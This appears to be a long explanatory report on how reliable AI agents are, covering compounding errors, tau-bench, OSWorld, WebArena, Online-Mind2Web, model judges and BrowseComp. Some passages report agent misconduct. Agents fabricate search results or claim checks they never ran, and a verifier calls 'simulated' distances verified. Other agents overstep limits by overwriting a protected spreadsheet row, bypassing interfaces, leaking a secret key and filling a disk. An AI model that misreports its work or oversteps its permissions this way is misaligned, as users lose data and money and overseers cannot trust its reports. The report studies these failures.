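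The experiment tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them reason in writing first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The models must therefore have become less accurate as the run went on, and the accuracy of individual turns confirmed this.

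Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history that the model received, making all the earlier answers correct in some versions and a chosen share wrong in others, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suspect it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

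Making the models larger solved only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse after one containing errors. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully fix this, but removing earlier turns from its input reduced the effect.

Reasoning made the largest difference. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were equally accurate on turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were wrong or correct. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, weakens the tendency to continue a pattern.

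Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once to find the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4's to about one in 1,900. Their accuracies per step are therefore 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference few benchmarks could detect.

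These results are probably better evidence of how errors spread than of why the best agents of 2025 failed. If GPT-5 made one error in 9,800 actions, it would almost never fail a METR task of 10 to 50 actions, yet it failed about half of the tasks near its horizon. An action in a software project is much harder than an addition, and the agent has to choose it as well as carry it out. The experiment deliberately removed that choice. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, and that their count of error-free steps gives no credit for repairing a mistake.

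### Where real runs go wrong

Wang and colleagues, who described the Alex Turner case, examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the final failure. Most of the tasks were research questions that required web searches, files or code.

Faults began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information, and in 26% an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it never ran. This early timing fits a hazard that declines during a task. But a fault can also lengthen a run, as in the Alex Turner case, which makes the fault fall earlier as a share of the run.

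In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven cases. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Some systems noticed that they were stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but the new plan usually kept the false belief that had caused the loop.

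Wang and colleagues report that no response fully removed the fault, but this follows almost entirely from how they chose the cases. They studied only failed runs and, within each, a fault that led to the failure, so a fault that an agent had fully repaired would not have counted. A language model did the annotation, and the study does not measure how well it agrees with human annotators, though in runs where humans had labelled the decisive mistake, the model placed the fault's origin within one step of that label 59% of the time.

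The Princeton-led *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how often agents recover, because it includes successful runs. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web use, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. The team then used a language model to search 1,634 of the run records, from three of the benchmarks, for particular kinds of behavior.

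Even successful runs usually contained errors. On two of the three benchmarks, agents almost never finished without at least one failed tool call. Runs in which an agent corrected such an error, or went back to an instruction it had missed, were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Runs in which it checked its result, for example by writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and easier tasks may give agents more opportunity to correct and check their work. Still, agents often succeeded after making an error, whereas the simplest compounding calculation assumes that any error makes the run fail.

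Extra reasoning helped less consistently on the leaderboard. Kapoor and colleagues compared four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, across different benchmarks and scaffolds. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. This is probably because an agent already works in small steps and sees the result of each one, so it needs extra reasoning less than a model that must add hundreds of numbers in one go.

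Some failures had little to do with the model. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. With the same model, scaffolds written for a specific benchmark also beat a general-purpose scaffold in most comparisons, including 11 of 12 on a set of software issues. A hazard rate estimated from such runs therefore partly reflects the reliability of the scaffold and the environment.

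### The same task, several times

METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. This is hard to reconcile with a literal half-life, in which every minute of every task carries the same risk of failure. GPT-5's chance of success would then range from 63% on a 90-minute task to 40% on a three-hour one, and it would succeed in all six runs on at most about 7% of the tasks. Because it did so on about a third, tasks of equal length must differ greatly in how hard they are for the agent. This supports the suggestion in Ord's footnote that much of the apparent decline in hazard could come from mixing easy and hard tasks.

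The finding also limits how much a user can gain by retrying. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, a user who made six attempts and could reliably recognize a good result would get one 98% of the time. With a third of the tasks ones the agent can never complete, retrying can't raise the success rate above about 67%.

τ-bench shows how repeated attempts at one customer-service request can turn out differently. In one of its 115 retail tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Davis will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The agent must find the rule, work out $54.04 and $41.64, tell her both, and process only the return. If it processes the exchange before it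 has read the rule properly, it can't undo the mistake.

Yao and colleagues start every attempt at a task with the same database and the same instructions for a second language model, which plays the customer. Differences in the wording of the conversation were enough to cause GPT-4o's drop from 61% to about 25% over eight attempts. Some of this inconsistency comes from the simulated customer rather than the agent. The successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that the customer in these tasks can use tools too, as in a technical-support call.

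Errors in a benchmark can also make an agent look consistently unable to do a task. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. An agent that does the right thing will fail a task with a wrong key every time. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, every model's accuracy rose considerably. The leaderboard team also had to discard the results of a scaffold in τ-bench's official release because it contained examples from the test itself. Such problems make METR's demand for far fewer than 1% errors look very difficult to meet.

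### Whether newer models are more consistent

Many agents have become far more accurate since GPT-4o. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether they had also become more dependable. They ran 15 models five times on each of the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and others from early 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls random variation in a model's output, to zero. Results still varied between runs, because differences in how servers schedule and round their calculations can change the output.

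Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time they attempted a task, but in a different order.

The conclusion depends partly on what Rabanser and colleagues mean by reliability. They wanted a measure independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails a task every time gets full marks for consistency. For each task they take the success rate p and calculate (2p − 1)². Out of five attempts, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten at every task therefore scores the same as one that succeeds on nine in ten. Most users would call the second agent far more reliable, because its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 59%, compared with 0.001% for the first.

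The overall score also includes whether the agent follows the same route and uses a similar amount of computing each time. That matters to an auditor, but less to someone who only wants the right answer. The small gains show that consistency in this broad sense improved little. The agents of 2026 could still have been much more likely than those of 2024 to get a task right five times running.

Most models coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail or changed the format of the data. Many were more sensitive to rewording a request, such as saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This weakness is odd, since a customer is at least as likely to phrase something unexpectedly as a database is to break.

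A user could tolerate inconsistent results if the agent warned when it was likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks can be perfectly calibrated by reporting 70% confidence every time, which doesn't help a user decide which results to check. For that, the agent has to rate its successes above its failures. Newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.

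Undetected failures also vary in how much harm they do. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. Rabanser and colleagues found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, although the newest models broke fewer rules overall. A benchmark that counts only successes gives an agent zero both for charging the wrong card and for declining to answer.

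## Browser and computer agents tested on copied websites and desktops

To test agents fairly on tasks such as shopping online or editing spreadsheets, researchers build private copies of websites and desktops that they can reset to the same state before every attempt. The two best-known tests are WebArena, for browser agents, and OSWorld, for computer-use agents. When each test was released, the best agent scored below 15%. By the end of 2025, the best reported OSWorld score was above 70%, but the test had changed since its release.

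### How an agent sees a screen and clicks on it

An agent can receive a screen as a screenshot or as text. The text is usually the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, links and fields on the screen, with their names. WebArena numbers every item on this list. If the "Add to Cart" button is number 1582, the agent presses it by asking to click element 1582. An agent that works from a screenshot has to give a position instead, such as 300 pixels from the left and 540 from the top. In OSWorld, it writes this as a line of code for pyautogui, a library that moves the mouse and presses keys. A third method, Set-of-Marks, combines the two by drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot.

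Agents that work from screenshots often choose the right thing to click but miss it. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 550 failures of early agents and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them. A missed click can also open a menu or an unrelated program, which the agent then has to close. These agents depended heavily on the layout they expected. In 28 tasks that they handled fairly well, moving or shrinking the window, or cluttering the screen with other programs, cut their success by more than 60%.

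An agent that chooses buttons from a numbered list can still choose the wrong one, but it can't miss the right one by clicking a few pixels away. However, some programs don't provide a list, and a spreadsheet's list is long because it includes the cells. Even after Xie and colleagues removed inessential items, they had to allow about 6,000 tokens per list to fit 90% of them. Numbered boxes also clutter a screenshot of a spreadsheet, and they don't help when the agent has to drag something to an exact point.

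Agents at first did better with text than with screenshots. In 2024, GPT-4 completed 12.24% of OSWorld tasks using the accessibility tree, a text description of what is on the screen, while the version with vision completed 5.26% using screenshots. Xie and colleagues still expected screenshots to work better in the long run because they work with any program. Less than a year later, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which uses only screenshots, beat all the earlier scores.

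Screenshots also cause timing errors, because each one shows a single moment. Most test software takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a new screenshot, which gives a menu time to open. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) cut this delay to less than 30 milliseconds. The agent then sometimes received a screenshot taken before its click had any visible effect, and had to wait and look again.

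### How WebArena and OSWorld work

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) chose the websites for *WebArena* by going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They built a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing an online store, using open-source software and data from real sites. They added a map, a calculator and a copy of Wikipedia.

The 812 tasks come from 241 templates with blanks to fill in, such as creating an account on one site identical to the user's account on another. If the task is to answer a question, a program compares the agent's answer with the correct one, or a language model judges whether the two mean the same. If the task is to take an action, a program inspects the website or its database. For example, one task is to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York. The program opens the newest post and checks that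 it is in the forum called "nyc" and contains the words "a car in NYC". This check allows many phrasings, but a post with nonsense around those words would also pass.

Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't list, and the agent should report this. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70% overall. Without that instruction it scored 14.41%, the best result at launch.

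OSWorld tests agents on a whole computer. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, inside a virtual machine. This is a simulated computer that a tester can restore to a saved state. The programs include the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Xie and colleagues took most of the tasks from forums, tutorials and similar sources, and set up each one as work already in progress, with files open. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours collecting and preparing the tasks.

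After each attempt, a script retrieves the relevant file or setting and compares it with what the task required. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the script checks whether any are left. Thirty tasks are impossible, and an agent gets full credit for saying so. An agent that called every task impossible would therefore score about 8%, which is higher than the scores of most agents that Xie and colleagues tested.

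People don't score 100% on either test. On WebArena, five graduate students in computer science completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking 110 seconds on average. About half of their failures were slips, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time. On OSWorld, computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. Xie and colleagues also gave people 100 WebArena tasks, of which they completed 88%, ten points more than in the original study. Human scores on these tests are therefore only approximate, and they describe students rather than people who use the programs every day.

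### Scores through 2025

OpenAI announced its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025 and reported success rates of 58.1% on WebArena and 38.1% on OSWorld. The best previous WebArena score was 57.1%, from an agent built specifically for browsing. The best previous score from an agent that, like OpenAI's, used only a screen, mouse and keyboard was 36.2%. The best previous OSWorld score was 22.0%.

The 38.1% is hard to compare with the 12.24% at launch. Xie and colleagues stopped each attempt after 15 steps, while OpenAI's table gives no step limit, and the company found that its agent did better with more steps. The test also changed in July 2025, when OSWorld's developers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, with a public table of results they had checked themselves. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of that table, gives 31.3% at 50 steps for the version of the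 model that OpenAI offered to developers. The seven-point drop could come from the step limit, the repaired tasks or differences in the setup.

The figures for late 2025 come from less direct sources. According to the AI news site Aigazine, which cites Anthropic staff, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about 61% in October. In December, Aigazine reported 72.6% for an agent that combined GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5. The step limit for each figure is unknown, but the size of the rise since January is fairly certain.

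The December figure exceeds the human score of 72.36% by less than one task. The students who set the human score worked on the original tasks, some of which had errors that the developers later repaired, and nobody has published a human score for the repaired version. An agent that scores 72.6% on that version may still do worse than the same students would.

By 2026 the leading models were well past this mark. Aggarwal and colleagues list developer-reported scores on OSWorld-Verified for four of them, ranging from 78.7% to 86.1%. In August 2026, Yutori's copy of the official table showed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in a single run with 100 steps, and the top agent at 90.2%.

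### What the audits found

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reviewed every task in a late-2025 version of OSWorld except eight that need a Google Drive account. It left those out because most testers do, as XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the developers' website, allows. One reviewer classified the remaining 361 tasks, and a second checked a random sample.

Most of the tasks are short, such as filling the background of a picture with green. The median task needs six actions, and only 5% need more than 50. Many also test skills other than clicking. About 15% need only a terminal, where a user types commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with a script. For example, a few lines of Python can fill every blank cell of a spreadsheet with the value above it. Agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than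 agents limited to the screen. Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded a library for editing spreadsheets when its scaffold included no such tool.

A user who only wants spreadsheet cells filled won't mind if the agent does it with a script. But a rise in OSWorld scores doesn't show whether agents got better at using a mouse or only at programming.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which Epoch AI calls normal for an AI benchmark. Some checks are too strict. In one task, the agent must find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the checking script also requires a noon pickup time, which isn't in the instructions. Other checks are too lax. When the agent is told to "zoom out a little bit" on a spreadsheet shown at 260%, zooming out to an unreadable 10% also passes.

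Ambiguous wording was more common and often the hardest part of a task. One instruction is to "align" the first text box on three slides, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed on whether a person could reasonably guess the right reading. They argue that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, because students completed 72%. But that limit only covers tasks where ambiguity made the students fail, and they could have guessed right on many other ambiguous tasks.

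OSWorld also changes over time, which undermines the main reason for using a copy. The July 2025 repair changed most of the instructions and checking scripts, and the developers have since changed about 10% of the instructions again. Another 10% of tasks use live websites. The check for one hotel search depends on the exact structure of a TripAdvisor page, so a redesign would make the task impossible. Scores can therefore rise because of repairs or fall because of website redesigns, even when the agents are the same.

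WebArena also has a repaired version, *WebArena-Lite* (2024), which keeps 165 quality-checked tasks. *WebATLAS* (2025), which used this subset, cites people's 78% completion rate on the original tasks as evidence that many of them are impossible. That evidence is weak, because about half of the human failures were misreadings or incomplete work. A score on the 165 selected tasks can't be compared with the 58.1% that OpenAI reported for the full set.

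### More steps and more time than a person

Agents are usually faster than people on METR's tasks, but computer-use agents in 2025 were much slower than people. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, a job they expect a beginner to finish in under 30 seconds.

Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the fewest steps each OSWorld task requires and compared 16 agents with that minimum. The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The best agent whose records are public completed 41.4% of the tasks, but scored only 15.6% when wasted steps were penalized. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test of business software, compared agents' step counts with people's. Agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps on simple tasks and 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones.

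Abhyankar and colleagues timed two agents. In one of them, GTA1, calls to a large model for planning and for judging the plans took 97% of the time, while screenshots and mouse actions took about 1%. Later steps can take three times as long as early ones because the prompt keeps growing. Abhyankar and colleagues attribute 23% of GTA1's errors to clicking in the wrong place, which added as many as 30 steps to a single task.

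How an agent received the screen still affected its efficiency in 2026. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of web pages, agents that used accessibility trees or numbered boxes typically needed no more steps than a person. GPT-5 mini, working from pixels alone, passed 48.9% of the tasks but only 19.0% within the number of steps a person took. Even the fastest combination of model and input took 3.7 times as long as people.

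The best agents have since become much faster on OSWorld. On a selection of 50 tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting averaged 90 seconds per task, roughly the pace of the students in 2024, and scored 90.8%. But less reasoning doesn't always save time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at its low setting and 268 at its medium one, because with little reasoning it kept repeating actions that had already failed. It scored 33.6% at the low setting and 57.6% at the medium one.

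### OSWorld 2.0

Scores on the original OSWorld tasks were above 80% when XLANG Lab released a much harder successor in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding the receipts in an email account, matching them with bank charges, and looking up missing employee details in an old report. A new email arrives partway through and changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by a language model.

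A program checks the result of each task against a list of points, about 27 on average. The main score is the share of tasks in which every point is correct. The partial score is the average share of points earned, so unfinished work also counts. The table shows some of the results at launch, with a limit of 500 steps. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
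|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 | $258 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | $269 |

Agents with similar partial scores can complete very different shares of the tasks. An agent that got 26 of 27 points right on every task would have a partial score of 96% but complete no tasks. One that got each point right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would have about the same partial score but complete about a quarter of the tasks (0.95^27). In the table, for example, allowing Claude Opus 4.7 several actions per step raised its completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2% but left its partial score almost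 unchanged.

Aggarwal and colleagues report a partial score of 76.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The comparable launch figure is the partial score of 54.8%. Using the best full-completion score from launch instead would make Astra's score look almost four times as high. Even the comparison between partial scores is loose, because Aggarwal and colleagues used a selection of 52 tasks and their own test software. The result suggests a large improvement in three months, but the share of tasks that Astra fully completed could be anything up to 76.9%. Epoch AI uses only full completion in its chart of OSWorld 2.0 results. The agents' tools can also differ. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent a direct command line alongside the mouse and keyboard, which most of the official launch runs did not have.

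Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The low success rates on the shorter tasks fit METR's finding that time horizons are shorter for computer use than for programming. Tasks were also hard for reasons other than length. Agents' average partial score was below 30% on 44% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour. For example, on a copied travel site, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent clicks where the close button was when it took the screenshot.

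Agents mostly failed because they forgot instructions, ignored messages that arrived during the work, or submitted results without checking them, not because they misclicked. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. The agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them.

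### What a copy leaves out

Resetting the environment makes results repeatable. Over five runs of the 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score varied by only about two points, so a ten-point gap between two agents on the same setup is unlikely to be luck. However, Aggarwal and colleagues found that several widely used tools for controlling a test computer did not always pass on keystrokes and clicks correctly.

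Zhou and colleagues built copies partly to avoid CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep out bots) and pages that change without warning, but a real user's agent can't avoid either. Designers can put some obstacles back, as OSWorld 2.0 does with its drifting advertisement and incoming emails, but the agent then meets only the ones they thought to include. A copy may also offer shortcuts that a real site would block. In about a third of the 216 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 runs that the OSWorld 2.0 team examined, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by reading a web application's internal data directly.

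Mistakes on a copy also have no real consequences. OpenAI trained its agent to ask for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email, and to hand control to the user for logins. A sample OSWorld prompt OpenAI published includes the computer's password and the instruction "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." The benchmark score therefore measures the agent under different instructions from those in the product.

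Checks on the end state can also miss harm done along the way. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent uploaded a project as requested but published a secret access key with it. Another filled the computer's last 398 megabytes of disk space with audio files. The developers found these cases through separate safety checks, which cover only some of the tasks.

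## Browser agents tested on the live web

In early 2025, Xue, Qi and colleagues ran six browser agents on Online-Mind2Web, a new test of everyday tasks on live websites. The best agent completed about six in ten tasks. Developers were then reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older test that also uses live sites. The researchers concluded in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) that the older scores had made agents look much better than they were.

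### Three hundred tasks on 136 websites

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, such as finding infant pajamas under $40 on the Macy's website or estimating the federal income tax on a salary of $158,500. Xue and colleagues adapted 225 of the tasks from two older collections and wrote the other 75. They graded difficulty by the number of steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks take up to five steps, the 143 medium ones six to ten, and the 74 hard ones at least eleven.

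Every run began on the website named in the task, and the researchers told the agents not to use Google. At least two people judged each run from its screenshots and list of actions, and a third settled disagreements. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed according to these people and two versions of an automatic judge called WebJudge.

| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge with GPT-4o | WebJudge with o4-mini |
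|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 61.3% | 71.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 59.7% | 47.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 39.8% | 30.0% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 40.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 35.8% | 24.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 34.7% | 27.0% |

Operator beat Claude Computer Use 3.7 by only 15 tasks, which could be due to chance. To save money, Xue and colleagues also stopped Claude after 50 steps and turned off its extended reasoning, while Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run. Claude did better on easy tasks, completing 90.4% against Operator's 83.1%. On medium and hard tasks together, Operator completed about 53% and Claude about 43%. Across all six agents, the average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and another 15.4 from medium to hard.

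Xue and colleagues were surprised that most of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. However, they ran SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E on the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the comparison shows that newer scaffolds added little to an unchanged model, not that agents as a whole had stood still. The two agents with newer models did about twice as well.

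### Why WebVoyager flattered agents

Browser Use's developers claimed an 89% success rate in late 2024, according to a blog post by Xue and colleagues about their study. The same agent completed 30% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web.

WebVoyager covers only 15 websites. Its designers adapted tasks from an older collection and had a language model generate more, and many of the tasks need hardly any navigation. To measure how easy they are, Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that searches Google, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and 22 of 100 sampled from Online-Mind2Web. On Online-Mind2Web, it solved almost half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

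Searching Google is a fair way to look up an airline's baggage allowance, because the user won't care how the agent found it. But a test is a poor measure of whether an agent can navigate a website if the agent can complete half of the tasks with one search each. Online-Mind2Web has the opposite bias, because it forbids this shortcut, which would sometimes help a real user.

Search shortcuts explain only part of the 89% score on WebVoyager, which also uses a lenient automatic judge. The judge is a language model that is given the screenshots and the agent's final answer, and it often marks a run as successful when the agent has invented the result. Its verdicts matched human verdicts in only 74% to 79% of runs, depending on the model used. It isn't known how many points each cause added, because the two tests differ in their tasks, websites and judges.

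### A language model as judge

Judging browsing records by hand is slow and expensive. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* quotes $3,500 for people to judge one agent's 300 runs on Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues designed WebJudge as a cheaper substitute.

One task is to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on the car-pricing site KBB and sort them by highest price. WebJudge first lists the requirements, such as the make, the years and the sort order. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those rated 3 or higher. Finally, it uses the requirements, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to return "success" or "failure". Selecting screenshots matters for long runs because 100 screenshots at once can exceed a model's context window, and the last one alone doesn't show how the agent got there.

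The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that maintains the test, tells developers not to give WebJudge anything the agent wrote, including its final answer, because invented claims cause false passes. An agent that opens the right page but gives the user the wrong price could therefore pass.

WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs when it used o4-mini and on 83.6% when it used GPT-4o. The GPT-4o version overstated the success rate of all six agents, by 7.8 points on average, while the o4-mini version understated it for all six, by an average of 3.8 points.

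An agreement rate can also make a judge look better than it is. If people mark 70% of runs as failures, a judge that marks every run as a failure agrees with them 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports judges' kappas against human labels on two sets of runs. WebJudge scored 0.44 and 0.26, WebVoyager's judge 0.31 and 0.13, and the paper's own judge 0.64 and 0.58. Giving the two older judges a newer model, GPT-5.2, helped only modestly.

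Model judges also did poorly in a broader test, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which compared 12 of them with experts who had labeled 1,302 runs from five benchmarks. For every judge, at least 30% of the runs it passed were failures according to the experts. In one run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put Cocoa Puffs in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal.

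Lù and colleagues found that the fixed rules used by benchmarks such as WebArena made fewer false passes than model judges but missed 44% of the successful runs. One agent correctly answered "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" but failed because the rule accepted only the park's name. On their sample of WebArena tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was 55% according to the experts, 64% with GPT-4o as the judge, and 31% under the fixed rules. WebArena's official scores may well be too low, while scores from model judges are often too high.

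A judge's wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out in the overall success rate. *StructAgent* (2026) checked a WebJudge-style judge on 150 runs and found that it had wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14. The judge was wrong on 21 runs, but the resulting success rate was only 4.7 points too low.

How much a judge's errors cancel out depends on the agent's success rate. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of failures and wrongly fails 10% of successes, an agent that succeeds on 30% of tasks scores 34% (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 70), and one that succeeds on 90% scores 82% (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10). The errors raise the weaker agent's score by 4 points and lower the stronger agent's by 8, although the judge's verdicts match people's on 90% of runs in both cases.

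Newer judges may be much more accurate. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 97.0% agreement with people for a judge that also examines the requests the browser sent to the website, which can show whether the site received the right search and filters. But the judge's own designers measured this, using runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use. Stronger agents may be harder to judge, since WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people least often on runs by Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator.

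### Finding information and taking action

Some tests on the live web only require an agent to find a fact. The best known is BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025 with 1,266 questions. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), the question writers started with a fact and combined several of its properties into a question that is hard to answer but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) quotes one that asks for a short-lived 1990s TV series starring an actor born in Tennessee, another who was a Caribbean immigrant, and a third whose father worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years.

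The question writers confirmed that GPT-4o, o1 and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve their questions, and that the answer did not appear on the first page of results in five Google searches. People also find the questions hard. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test in which people with a search engine solved 30%, even though they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

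OpenAI's Deep Research solved about half of the questions at launch, probably because it kept searching. Allabadi and colleagues gave 60 of them to an open-source agent that makes one search and reads the top result, and it answered none correctly. One system each from Anthropic and Google also scored zero. Their modified version of the open-source agent, which split up each question and searched repeatedly, answered six correctly.

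Scores have since risen steeply. LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*, a tracker of published results, listed the best score as 92.1 in autumn 2026, a figure reported by the model's developer. Some of this rise could come from memory, because a model that can recall an answer from training can use the web just to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* therefore offers 335 new questions. People solved 31% of these, almost the same share as on BrowseComp, so a model that does much worse on the new set probably relied on memory for the original one.

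A high BrowseComp score is weak evidence that an agent can book a trip or buy a chair, because the agent doesn't have to log in, fill in a form or pay. If it follows a false lead, it loses some time and searches again, and it can check a candidate against every clue before it answers, whereas an agent that books the wrong date has already spent the user's money. OpenAI itself compares BrowseComp to programming competitions, which it calls an "incomplete but useful" test of coding agents.

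Online-Mind2Web comes closer to this kind of work because the agent has to operate each site's menus and filters. But most of the examples in Xue and colleagues' paper end with the right page or list on the screen rather than with an order, so Operator's 61% score does not measure how often it would have completed a purchase.

### How browser agents fail

Wrong or missing filters and sort orders caused 57.7% of Operator's failures on Online-Mind2Web, and navigation errors caused another 19.6%. In the Mercedes-Benz task, Operator misread a constraint and set the years to 2001–2012 instead of 2004–2012. WebJudge's instructions require an exact match for such ranges. That is strict, since the most expensive cars could well be the same in both ranges, but a user who relied on the filter might buy a car up to three years older than intended.

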